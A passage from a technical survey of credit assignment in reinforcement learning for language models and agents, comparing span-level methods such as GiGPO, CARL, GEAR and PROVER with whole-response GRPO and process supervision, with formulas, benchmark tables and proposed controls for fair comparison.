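| Open the wrong item | 3 | 0.73 | +0.19 |
| Open the right item | 1 | 0.90 | +0.36 |
| Click "Next Page" | no purchase | 0 | −0.54 |

The ranking is sensible, but the wrong item still gets positive credit because the run later succeeded. Its credit is lower than the right item's only because of the discount. Each reward is a single sample of what followed the action, so GiGPO needs many visits to the same state to average out chance in later steps.

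Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on WebShop and ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household chores in which a run can last 50 steps. The table shows success rates in percent for two sizes of Qwen2.5, with $F = 1$.

| Method | 1.5B, ALFWorld | 1.5B, WebShop | 7B, ALFWorld | 7B, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

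The extra calculation took 0.54 seconds in a training step of about 363 seconds. Repeated states were common in ALFWorld, where fewer than 35% of the groups contained just one action. If no state repeats, the second term is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO.

Later results for GiGPO were weaker. When Jung and colleagues tested it with a newer 4-billion-parameter model, it raised ALFWorld success from 93.8% to 97.0% but lowered WebShop success from 45.7% to 40.9%.

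GiGPO also depends on recognizing when two states are equivalent, and small differences, such as a changed advertisement, can cause it to miss a match. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) adds an explicit function for determining which states count as equivalent.

### Separate credit for the query and the extraction

A tool call involves at least two skills: asking for the right information and using what comes back. Kumar and colleagues give each one its own credit in a method called CARL, short for competence-aware reinforcement learning. It divides a run into three kinds of span:

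- **Invoke:** the model reasons and writes a block of code, which may contain a search. The span ends when the block closes, and the program's output joins the prefix.
- **Assimilate:** the model reads the output and writes a short summary of the relevant facts. The summary then replaces the raw output.
- **Commit:** the model writes its final answer.

A run with $K$ tool calls has $2K + 1$ spans. The raw output is gone before the model writes its next span, so it never appears among the tokens the update trains on, and CARL needs no mask. For one tool call, the credits are

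$$\begin{aligned}
A_{\text{invoke}} &= V(\text{with raw output}) - V(\text{before the call}),\\
A_{\text{assimilate}} &= V(\text{with summary}) - V(\text{with raw output}),\\
A_{\text{commit}} &= R - V(\text{with summary}).
\end{aligned}$$

In one failed run that Kumar and colleagues examined, the model had to find when a film's director was born. The search returned a passage with the director's name and birth year, but the model's summary kept only the name. The critic gave the query +0.28 and the summary −0.22. The table includes an invented starting value of 0.40 to complete the calculation.

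| Span | What happened | Value before | Value after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoke | The query found the right passage | 0.40 | 0.68 | +0.28 |
| Assimilate | The summary lost the birth year | 0.68 | 0.46 | −0.22 |
| Commit | The answer was wrong | 0.46 | 0 | −0.46 |
| Sum | | | | −0.40 |

An outcome-reward method with the same baseline would give all three spans −0.40 and discourage a good query. Generalized advantage estimation with $\lambda = 1$ wouldn't help, because no span in a failed run could get positive credit.

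The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 and compared CARL with Search-R1, an earlier method for training models to search, which has PPO and GRPO versions. The scores are the average percentage of exactly correct answers on three benchmarks whose questions usually need several searches.

| Model | Search-R1 with GRPO | Search-R1 with PPO | CARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 25.8 | 24.8 | 35.4 |
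| 7B | 31.5 | 35.5 | 42.2 |

The 7B model's largest gain over PPO was on MuSiQue, a benchmark of two- to four-step questions not used in training, where its score rose from 22.1% to 30.4%. On questions that the original model could sometimes answer unaided, the trained model used a tool 39% of the time, compared with 83% for Search-R1 with PPO, and answered more of them correctly. A search adds little value when the model probably knows the answer, so it gets little credit.

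To test whether CARL's summaries alone could explain these gains, Kumar and colleagues kept the summaries and the rest of the interface at 3B but replaced span credit with token-level credit ($\lambda = 0.95$). The average fell from 35.4% to 25.1%, about the same as Search-R1's. This is unusually direct evidence that the credit assignment method matters.

Lower values of $\lambda$ worked better for CARL, unlike in most of the token-level PPO experiments. On five benchmarks with a 3B model, the average was 48.0% at $\lambda = 0$, 44.8% at 0.5 and 40.9% at 1. CARL's critic needs to make only a few predictions per run, each after a large change in the prefix, which may make the values easier to predict. When these predictions were checked, the predicted value rose after 79% of successful extractions and fell after 72% of extractions that lost an answer.

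The critic first trains on 32,000 runs from the original model, half with tools required and half with tools forbidden. Skipping this stage cut the 3B model's average across the five benchmarks to 39.8%. At 7B, preparing the critic took about 420 GPU-hours, slightly more than the reinforcement learning itself. The Search-R1 PPO baseline in the table had the same preparation, so that preparation doesn't explain CARL's lead over it.

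Better credit assignment can't fix a poor search engine. Of 100 wrong MuSiQue answers the researchers examined, 48 came from irrelevant search results and only 16 from bad summaries. Switching the trained 7B model to a commercial search engine raised its MuSiQue score from 30.4% to 45.0%.

### GEAR: spans that ignore tool boundaries

One turn may contain a plan, a choice of tool and the details of a query, and only one of these may be wrong. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, therefore let spans start and end anywhere in the model's text. They compare the model with a "teacher", which is the same model with the reference solution added to its prompt. For each token, they compute

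$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t^*)}.$$

Here $s_t^*$ is the prefix with the solution added. A large value means adding the solution makes the token much less likely under the model. They rescale these values within each run to a number $d_t$ between 0 and 1.

A span starts when $d_t$ exceeds 0.1 and ends when the model's entropy exceeds 1.5 times its level at the start. All tokens in the span take the first token's $d_t$, while tokens outside any span keep their own. GEAR then multiplies the GRPO advantage $A$ by

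$$W_t = 1 + 0.2\,(0.5 - d_t)\,\text{sign}(A).$$

For a span with $d_t = 0.8$, the multiplier is 0.94 in a successful run and 1.06 in a failed one. Suspicious text therefore gets slightly less credit in a successful run and a slightly larger penalty in a failed one, but the sign of its credit never changes, so GEAR would still penalize the good query in the film example. Rescaling within the whole run also makes the boundaries depend on later text.

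Although these adjustments are small, Li and colleagues report large gains over GRPO. On mathematics problems with a Python tool, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 67.6% to about 74%. On ToolSandbox, which tests sequences of tool calls, the score rose from 34.6% to 42.3% at 4B and from 38.3% to 53.7% at 8B. It is hard to see why multipliers between 0.9 and 1.1 would have such a large effect, so these results need replication.

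When GEAR started a new span at each tool call instead, its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 68.2%, the lowest of all the segmentation rules tested. Kumar and colleagues got their best results from tool boundaries, but their method, CARL, estimates the value at both ends of a span. The tool-call version of GEAR weights the whole span by the $d_t$ of its first token, which may have little to do with the query written hundreds of tokens later. The result is evidence against weighting a long span by its first token rather than against using tool calls as boundaries.

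### PROVER: testing one promising span

Sampling continuations at every turn of every run takes too much compute for most agents. PROVER, a September 2026 method by Jung and colleagues, measures one span per group:

1. **Propose.** In a group of eight runs with one to three successes, a judge model reads the shortest successful run and searches the failed ones for a recurring mistake. It picks up to four consecutive turns that avoided the mistake.
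2. **Verify.** The algorithm restores the text and the environment just before and just after those turns, and samples eight continuations from each point.
3. **Credit.** If the success rate is higher after the span, the algorithm adds the difference to the GRPO advantage of the span's tokens.

Suppose two of the eight runs succeeded, so a successful run has an advantage of +0.75 before any division by the standard deviation. If two of eight continuations starting before the span succeed, and six of eight starting after it succeed, the chosen turns get +1.25 and the rest of the run keeps +0.75.

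PROVER ignores negative differences, so it never penalizes a harmful span. It also gives useless spans too much credit. If the value is 0.5 both before and after a span, chance alone produces an average bonus of about 0.10.

The table shows average scores across ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions for two Qwen3.5 models. "GRPO, extra runs" adds about as many runs as PROVER adds continuations. CriticSearch has a judge model label each action good or bad and uses the labels directly as credit.

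| Method | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO, extra runs | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| GiGPO | 55.5 | 59.9 |
| SPO-chain | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| SPO-tree | 42.4 | 60.4 |
| CriticSearch | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

The SPO scores come from simplified versions of SPO. For example, SPO-chain divided each selected successful run into three roughly equal parts instead of using token probabilities to place the boundaries. The reported error ranges include variation across repeated evaluations but not across repeated training, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

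Choosing the span well was important. With random spans, the 4B model scored 42.4% on WebShop, below GRPO's 45.7% and PROVER's 47.9%. On the search questions, 20% of random spans had a positive estimate, compared with 63% of the judge's choices. The judge didn't need to be especially strong, and the largest one tested did worse than a smaller version in all three environments.

At the 4B model size, PROVER generated 2% to 17% more tokens per training step than GRPO. Each training step took 10% longer on ALFWorld and 62% longer on the search questions, because PROVER also waits for the judge and restores environments.

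### When an agent can't go back

Feeding a prefix back to a model restores a text-only state, apart from small numerical differences, but it doesn't undo a purchase, recover a deleted file or bring back an earlier version of a web page. Jung and colleagues could restore their environments because they control them, but this isn't possible on the live internet.

Two results in the survey by Zhang show why this matters. The first concerns an environment that the algorithm can restore completely. Let $h$ be the full state before a span, including anything the text leaves out. The effect of writing span $z$ instead of an alternative $z'$ is

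$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h, z] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid h, z'].$$

The algorithm can restore $h$, try each span and average the difference in reward. Zhang proves that this average is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$ if both branches use the same later policy, time limit, checker and source of randomness. If the alternatives are sampled from the model, the average of $\Delta$ over them is the span's advantage in that state.

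The algorithm has to run the span's commands again in each branch. If it instead restored the state after a search, every branch would keep the original search result, and the estimate would include the luck of that one result. In the time-out example, continuations from that point would give an estimate of +0.30 or −0.20 instead of the query's true advantage of +0.25. PROVER avoids this problem by assuming that the same turns always produce the same result.

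Zhang's second result shows what can go wrong with text alone. Imagine that a fair coin is tossed out of sight, and the record of the run never mentions it. The agent takes action 1 whenever the coin lands heads and action 0 whenever it lands tails. Every run succeeds. Two different worlds would produce exactly this record:

- In the first, action 1 always works, and action 0 works only on tails. Always taking action 1 would succeed every time, and always taking action 0 would succeed half the time, so action 1 is better by 0.5.
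- In the second, action 0 always works, and action 1 works only on heads. Now action 1 is worse by 0.5.

Recorded text cannot distinguish these worlds, however much of it there is, so even the sign of the credit is unknown. Restoring a run with the coin still showing heads and trying action 0 would distinguish them, because action 0 then fails in the first world and succeeds in the second.

The example works only because the agent's choice depends on something missing from the record. In ordinary training, the model chooses its actions using only the prefix, so this can happen only if the record omits part of the prefix, such as a screenshot or an earlier tool result.

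GiGPO can also misassign credit if it matches states by the current page alone. Suppose two runs reach the same page of search results, but one has already opened the first item and found that it fits the request. That run is more likely to choose the item and succeed. GiGPO then credits that choice with the benefit of the earlier check.

When an environment can't be restored, a critic or judge can still assign useful credit, but Zhang treats its scores as predictions unless someone has tested them against real continuations. Developers could run this test in a sandbox copy of the environment. They should also repeat identical branches there, since any estimated effect smaller than the variation between repeats could be noise.

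## When splitting beats a single outcome reward, and when it does not

Splitting can require restoring environments, sampling continuations or training critics, none of which a single outcome reward needs. GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE need only a checker and a group of finished responses. The plain policy gradient with a leave-one-out baseline is also unbiased, whereas a poor critic or a boundary that depends on later text can bias span-level credit. Splitting is worthwhile only if it reduces noise enough to justify the extra work and the risk of bias.

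### The case for one reward per response

Ahmadian and colleagues favour treating a response as one action partly because the next state is certain once the model has written a token. The table shows the percentage of cases in their summary and chat tests where GPT-4 preferred each trained model's output to a reference response.

| Method | Baseline | Summaries | Chat, Pythia 6.9B | Chat, Llama 7B |
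|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out REINFORCE, four samples | Other responses to the prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE | Running average of all rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient | Critic's prediction at each token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Critic's prediction at each token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The middle two rows give the cleanest comparison because both methods use the full reward and differ mainly in the baseline. A separate baseline for every prefix did no better than one running average. But neither method measures the change in value across a piece of text, so the comparison provides little evidence about span advantages.

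The outputs were also very short. On the Llama chat task, responses averaged 61 tokens with leave-one-out REINFORCE and only 17 with PPO, which suggests the PPO run went badly. Ahmadian and colleagues say they did not explore training with intermediate rewards.

Another argument for outcome rewards is that they reinforce a whole successful response, including any wrong turns it recovered from. To solve hard problems, a model has to try ideas that may fail, notice when they do and recover. Span credit penalizes the failed idea even when the response recovers, so the model may stop trying such ideas.

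This argument is weaker than it looks, because outcome training also makes the false sum in the bird problem less likely, though more slowly. The false sum lowered the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.60. With the prompt's value of 0.50 as the baseline, outcome credit gives the false sum +0.50 in the six responses out of ten that recover and −0.50 in the other four, an average of +0.10. The average over everything the model might write at that point is +0.40. The false sum therefore falls 0.30 below that average, and this difference is its span advantage.

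The argument does hold in two situations. First, if a critic undervalues text that looks like a detour, span credit penalizes useful exploration as well as mistakes. Second, exploration may help only later in training, once the model is better at recovering. The value of a prefix measures the current model's chance of success and excludes that future benefit, so slower learning could preserve a habit that becomes useful.

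Whole-response credit works at scale, since DeepSeek trained the specialist models for DeepSeek-V4 with GRPO. But DeepSeek may have chosen it as much for simplicity as for performance.

### Step-level credit hidden in GRPO

Responses in a GRPO group often begin with the same words. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, show that this overlap already gives shared text its own credit. Suppose a model writes four short solutions to the bird problem:

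| Response | First step | Second step | Answer | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the meeting time | Add the speeds | 80 km | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Find the meeting time | Add the speeds | 90 km | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Find the meeting time | Subtract the speeds | 1,200 km | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Add up the bird's legs | Sum the series | 80 km | 1 | +1 |

The first three responses start with identical text after an identical prompt, so the update that makes this text more likely is the same in all three. Their advantages of +1, −1 and −1 simply add up to −1. Crediting each copy with −1/3 would have the same effect. For any text shared by a set of responses $C$,

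$$\sum_{i \in C} \hat A_i = |C| \times \frac{\text{mean}_C(R) - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where $|C|$ is the number of responses in the set and $\text{mean}_C(R)$ is their average reward. That average is also an estimate of the value after the shared text, with the responses themselves serving as continuations.

| Text | Found in responses | Sum of advantages | Mean reward | Equivalent credit per copy |
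|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting time | 1, 2, 3 | −1 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Add the speeds | 1, 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 80 km | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| 90 km | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Subtract the speeds, 1,200 km | 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| All of response 4 | 4 | +1 | 1 | +1 |

The proof assumes that the algorithm makes one update per batch, so that all importance ratios equal 1, and that every token in the group has the same weight. Dividing by each response's length would give the copies different weights.

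This hidden credit differs from a span advantage because it compares the expected reward after each step with the expected reward at the prompt, rather than just before the step. The step that adds the speeds raises the mean reward from 1/3 to 1/2, so its estimated span advantage is +1/6, or +1/3 after dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5. GRPO gives this step a credit of 0. TEMPO, which estimates values from shared prefixes, explicitly adds the change in value across the step that GRPO leaves out.

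The result is also an identity, so it describes the update that GRPO already makes and adds no information. Its practical importance depends on how much text the responses share. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. With six responses per group, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no step-level structure, and with 36 per group, none of 1,100 did. But two responses that share only their first token can be enough to create that structure. The shared portion grew during training as the model's responses became more alike. Once a response diverges from all the others, every remaining token gets ordinary outcome credit, so a long solution that diverges in its first paragraph gets ordinary outcome credit for nearly all of its text.

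Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in the factor $|C|$. In the example, GRPO triples the penalty on the step that finds the meeting time, which makes the model less likely to begin the way the successful first response did. Their fix, λ-GRPO, divides each token's term by the number of responses that share the token. They first tried it on a toy task in which GPT-2 chose left or right four times. One path earned +1, paths that began the same way earned a negative reward, and all the others earned +0.7. With one shared step and a reward of −1 for the paths that shared it, λ-GRPO took the best path 75% of the time near the end of training. GRPO had found that path early on but had stopped taking it entirely by then.

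Results on five mathematics benchmarks were less uniform. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with and without a penalty for drifting from the original model.

| Model | Drift penalty | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | No | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Yes | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 1B | No | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama 1B | Yes | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

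Because the benchmarks are small, each Qwen average has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Only the 7.4-point gap in the first row is clearly larger than chance would explain, and in that row GRPO had made the model worse. All four λ-GRPO runs reached a higher peak validation accuracy than GRPO, in less than half as many steps on average.

The factor $|C|$ belongs in the policy gradient, which weights each choice by how often the model makes it. λ-GRPO divides by $|C|$, which gives rare choices extra weight, so it no longer follows the gradient of expected reward. Its gains may come from keeping the model's responses varied. Those gains also show that a simple change to token weights can match many of the published gains from span credit, so beating untuned GRPO is weak evidence for any particular explanation.

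### Tests of tokens and steps on small models

Several experiments by Fan seem to count against fine-grained credit. They used models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters and mostly competition mathematics.

Some of the measurements favour splitting. Fan found that success varies more across spans than across tokens. Fan also estimated the chance of success at eight positions in each response, and the two largest changes made up 71–84% of the total change. Because sampling noise can create apparent jumps, Fan simulated responses whose chance of success changed smoothly and added the same noise. Depending on the model, the change was more concentrated in 24–56% of correct responses and 51–68% of wrong ones than in 90% of the simulated responses, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Many responses therefore seem to contain decisive passages.

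Updating only forking tokens did worse than GRPO in one comparison. In another, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 63.6% on MATH-500 after 25 steps with this approach and 63.4% with GRPO, even though the approach updated only about 40 tokens per step. But this model had an unusually simple problem, which was that 63% of its responses fell into repetitive loops when it always chose the most likely next token. Training mostly changed the first few tokens so that the model stopped repeating the question.

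Another version updated the model using only one important window of 32 tokens. It moved the model a fifth to a half as far from its starting point as GRPO did, but the two methods reached the same accuracy for the same amount of movement.

Fan then tested whether span values could guide a search while the model was writing. At each step, the model wrote several candidate spans, and the algorithm sampled complete continuations from each one and kept the candidate whose continuations produced the most correct answers. The baseline was a majority vote among 16 independent responses.

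| Search | Tokens used, relative to 16 responses | Accuracy relative to majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Two candidates, two continuations each | 0.7–2.1 times | −9.6 to +2.8 points |
| Four candidates, four continuations each | 2.8–8.3 times | +8.0 to +15.2 points for three Qwen models |

With roughly equal compute, search did not reliably beat voting, even though only search used the known correct answer. The larger search beat voting for the Qwen models but used several times as much compute. Even with the larger search, all five models solved fewer problems than they solved at least once in 16 ordinary attempts.

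None of these experiments trained a model on span advantages. The forking-token and window methods restricted which tokens changed, while a span method estimates the value before and after each passage and can penalize a mistake inside a successful response. The search tested decisions during generation. A success rate estimated from two continuations has a standard error of 0.35 when the true chance of success is 0.5, so the smaller search often kept the wrong candidate and had to continue from it. Similar errors occur in training, but they average out over thousands of spans.

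Fan's main objection is to the training objective, and it also applies to span credit. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 150 steps of GRPO mostly made the model give its most common answer more consistently. Accuracy on single responses sampled at a temperature of 1 rose from 38.8% to 51.4%. At a lower temperature, majority-vote accuracy over 16 responses fell from 68.0% to 66.8%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 83.6%.

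Suppose a model cannot distinguish between problems in a group where the usual method works for 70% and a subtle condition changes the answer for the rest. Always using the usual method gives the highest expected reward, 0.70. Using it 70% of the time and the alternative 30% of the time would give only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, but the model would still answer some of the unusual problems correctly. Exact span credit has the same expected gradient as an outcome reward, so it would also push the model towards the usual method, perhaps faster. Changing what the model learns would require a different objective, because better credit only reduces the noise in learning the current one.

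### More responses or finer credit?

The extra computation that span credit requires could instead be used to generate more responses. Zhang reports that no paper had systematically compared these uses of a fixed compute budget, and conjectures that finer credit becomes the better choice as outputs get longer.

A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a response has $K$ equally important spans, a 0-or-1 reward and a success probability of $p$. Whole-response credit gives every span $R - p$, so the expected squared credits sum to $Kp(1-p)$. Exact span advantages have squares that sum to only $p(1-p)$. If the algorithm estimates the value at each boundary from $N$ continuations, the sampling errors add $Kp(1-p)/N$. Taking these sums as the measure of gradient noise, splitting reduces it by a factor of

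$$\frac{Kp(1-p)}{p(1-p)\,(1 + K/N)} = \frac{KN}{K+N}.$$

With eight spans and nine continuations, noise falls by a factor of 72/17, or 4.2. Generating the response and all its continuations takes $1 + N(K+1)/2 = 41.5$ times as many tokens as the response alone. Using those tokens to generate 41.5 independent responses instead would reduce the noise by a factor of 41.5. Sampling independent responses is therefore about ten times better by this measure, and it remains better for any number of spans and continuations.

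Measuring time instead of tokens can reverse the result. VinePPO's training steps for a 7-billion-parameter model took only 1.9 times as long as PPO's, because the hardware generated the continuations in parallel and the model did not train on them. Training on 4.2 times as many responses could easily increase the time by more than that factor of 1.9. This advantage shrinks as generation takes up more of the training time.

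Estimating values with a tree or a critic changes the trade-off. Tree methods also train on the branches they sample, so few tokens are used only to estimate values. A critic adds a roughly fixed amount of compute per token, and an accurate one would reduce noise by the full factor of $K$. Zhang's conjecture is therefore most plausible for trees and critics, since longer outputs can contain more useful spans. With independent continuations, the reduction never exceeds a factor of $N$, while the number of tokens generated keeps growing with $K$.

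In the few experiments that controlled for the amount of generated text, splitting looks better than the calculation suggests. TreeRL beat independent sampling when both generated about the same number of tokens. Jung and colleagues found that extra responses didn't help GRPO, and Qian and colleagues found the same on most benchmarks. Both teams' own methods beat GRPO.

If extra responses don't help, the kind of noise in this calculation probably didn't limit GRPO in those runs. The successful methods also change the average update. PROVER adds only positive bonuses, and the method of Qian and colleagues sometimes replaces a wrong ending with a correct one. Their gains may come partly from these changes and partly from more precise credit.

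### What finer credit has improved

The best evidence for splitting is faster learning. VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in fewer steps and less time, and MA-RLHF needed about half as many updates as PPO. Faster learning is useful even if PPO would eventually reach the same accuracy, because training runs usually stop while the model could still improve.

VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than other methods at the same training accuracy, possibly because whole-response credit reinforces everything in a successful solution, including errors and incidental wording that don't transfer to new problems. Learning more from each example matters when suitable problems are scarce. But restricting GRPO's updates to unlikely tokens also greatly improved its test accuracy, so better generalization doesn't necessarily require span values.

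Two token-level methods help separate the benefit of locating important text from the benefit of changing the token weights. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OAR-P, which replaces each token in turn with a blank and measures how much the model's distribution over final answers changes. OAR-G, a version that needs less compute, estimates the effect of all the tokens from one backward pass. Both give influential tokens more of GRPO's advantage and other tokens less, while keeping the total the same.

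As a control, they also trained with random token weights. The table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks for three Qwen models.

| Token weights | 7B | Math-7B | Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Based on entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

Random weights gave no improvement, so uneven weighting alone doesn't explain the gains. Putting the weight on influential tokens added about 2 points. GRPO also tolerates noise well, since random weights lowered its score by at most half a point. All responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, and OAR never changes the sign of the credit, so these results may not apply to long reasoning or to methods that penalize mistakes in successful responses.

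Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) adapt generalized advantage estimation to work without a critic in *GRPO-λ*, which is unrelated to λ-GRPO. They report average gains of more than 3 points over GRPO on five benchmarks, with no significant increase in training time. One motivation is that the group's mean reward is a biased estimate of the value at later tokens. This error in the baseline makes the policy gradient noisier but does not bias it.

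It is less clear that the method assigns credit to useful steps. It uses the same GRPO advantage at every position, so at the start of an update, token $i$ of $T$ simply has its credit multiplied by

$$1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{T-i} = \frac{1 - \lambda^{T-i+1}}{1-\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.99$, the multiplier is 1 for the last token, 63 for a token 99 places earlier and close to 100 near the start of a long response. These weights depend only on a token's position. Parthasarathi and colleagues also tried a version that gives the earliest tokens the smallest weights, and report that every version beat GRPO. If opposite weightings both help, the gain probably doesn't come from finding the steps that mattered. Unless the code rescales them, larger weights also weaken the relative effect of the penalty for drifting from the original model, and that alone could speed up learning.

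Gains from finer credit tend to be largest when responses have to be short. For example, SPO-tree's lead over GRPO almost disappeared at the longest output limit. Fan shows that a length limit can exaggerate an improvement. GRPO seemed to raise the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model by 1.0 to 5.5 points. When the model had to state an answer on reaching the limit, both before and after training, the difference fell to between −0.9 and +1.5 points. Another method, designed to keep responses within the limit, beat GRPO by 5.2 to 7.0 points in ordinary tests, but with forced answers the differences were −0.5 and +0.2 points.

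Reaching an answer in fewer tokens makes the model cheaper and faster to use. But a length penalty or a forced answer may achieve this with much less work, so developers who want shorter responses should compare span credit with those options too.

### A fair comparison

A convincing test would train the same starting model on the same problems and change only how credit is assigned. Each control below rules out a different explanation for a higher score.

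| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Equal total tokens, including continuations, and a separate comparison at equal wall-clock time | The method used more computation |
| A baseline tuned with as many trial runs as the new method | The baseline had poor settings |
| Random boundaries with the same span lengths | Any split of that size would have worked |
| The same token mask for both methods | Skipping predictable tokens produced the gain |
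| Several complete training runs per method | One run was lucky |
| Evaluation with enough tokens to finish | The method only learned to answer before a limit |

Methods with equal token budgets can require very different training runs. VinePPO used 512 responses per step. If each response has eight spans and nine continuations per boundary, GRPO could use the same number of tokens to generate about 21,000 responses per step or to train for about 41 times as many steps. The baseline should use whichever option works better on validation problems, because very large groups may be a poor use of the budget. Time should be compared separately, on the same hardware, because generating continuations in parallel increases time proportionally less than it increases token count.

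The algorithm can create the random boundaries by shuffling the order of the span lengths within each response. Spans of 20, 60, 10 and 30 tokens might become spans of 10, 30, 20 and 60. This changes the positions of the value estimates but not their number. A further control could keep the original boundaries and shuffle the estimated credits among the spans, much as OAR's random weights tested whether the location of the credit mattered.

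The mask has to match because it can account for most of an apparent gain, as it did for SPO-chain on grade-school mathematics.

Each method needs several training runs because many reported gains are only 1 to 3 points. If runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, three runs per method give the difference between two methods a standard error of 0.8 points, so a 1-point lead would be hard to distinguish from chance. Eight runs per method would reduce the standard error to 0.5 points. Testing one trained model repeatedly doesn't help, because it measures only variation in that model's answers, not variation between training runs.

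Most papers meet only some of these standards. Zhang checked what 42 papers on credit assignment reported:

| Item | Papers, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with a method that gives one credit to the whole response or run | 40 |
| An experiment that isolates the credit-assignment component | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 in full, 21 in part |
| A measured figure for the extra computation | 21, plus 2 with an indirect measure |
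| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training runs, compared with 9 of the 27 on agents and groups of agents. The 42 papers were not a random sample. Zhang counted what they reported, so an item missing from a paper doesn't mean that its method fails. The lack of comparisons with matched budgets is especially serious for methods that sample continuations, because one method can do better when tokens are equal and the other when time is equal.

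## How span-level credit compares with process supervision

Process supervision trains on judgements of each step, traditionally about whether it is correct. A span advantage instead measures whether the span raised the model's chance of success.

### Correct steps and useful steps

The two measures agree on the false sum in the bird problem, which is wrong and lowers the chance of success. They differ on text that doesn't affect the answer. Suppose the model has corrected the sum and has a 0.95 chance of success when it adds one of two remarks. "40 is an even number" is correct but useless. "The bird turns round exactly ten times" is wrong, since an idealized bird would turn infinitely often, but harmless because the calculation never uses the number.

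| Span | Correctness | Value before | Value after | Span advantage | Whole-response credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea that only the time matters | Correct | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| The false sum | Wrong | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 | +0.50 |
| "40 is an even number" | Correct | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | +0.50 |
| "The bird turns round exactly ten times" | Wrong | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | +0.50 |

The last column assumes a correct final answer. Some automatic scorers rate each span by the value after it, so they would give both remarks higher scores than the idea that solved the problem.

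A correct step can lower the chance of success. If the bird starts beside the slower cyclist, its first leg takes 60/56 hours, but calculating this commits the model to summing infinitely many legs. If the chance of success falls from 0.50 to 0.35, the step has an advantage of −0.15, though anyone checking it for correctness would approve it.

Zhang warns against using "credit" to mean predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution alike. Causal contribution is the natural measure if only the answer matters. If someone will rely on the reasoning, as in a proof or a medical assessment, the false remark about the bird is a defect even though it did not harm the answer.

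### From human labels to sampled ones

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school mathematics. Both gave similar rates of wrong final answers, and outcome supervision needed less labelling. Sound reasoning required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. The best approach cut the share of correct answers that had faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

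OpenAI then collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) used such labels to train process reward models, which score each step. To compare kinds of supervision, they used a large process reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller models on its labels for each step, its single verdict on each solution, or checks of the final answer. Each smaller model then chose from 500 solutions, and the models trained on step labels made the best choices at every amount of training data. The comparison didn't involve reinforcement learning.

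Stricter judging explains part of the step labels' lead over final-answer checks, since single verdicts on whole solutions also beat those checks, which accept some badly reasoned solutions. Step labels worked better than single verdicts, so locating the errors helped too.

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with sampled continuations. It labels a step by either the share of continuations that reach the correct answer or whether any of them does. Under the second rule, the false sum would almost always count as a good step, because its value is 0.60 and the probability that eight continuations all fail is 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007.

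A model trained on the first kind of label predicts the value of a prefix, as a critic does. The term "process reward model" therefore covers both models that judge correctness and models that predict success. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that process reward models trained on automatic labels had improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2% when used as rewards in reinforcement learning.

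### Progress under another model

Setlur and colleagues argue that a step reward should measure progress, meaning the change in the chance of success across the step. That is the span advantage, except that they measure it with a different model, which they call the prover. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\mu$ is the prover, the credit for span $k$ is

$$Q^\pi(S_k, z_k) + \alpha A^\mu(S_k, z_k),$$

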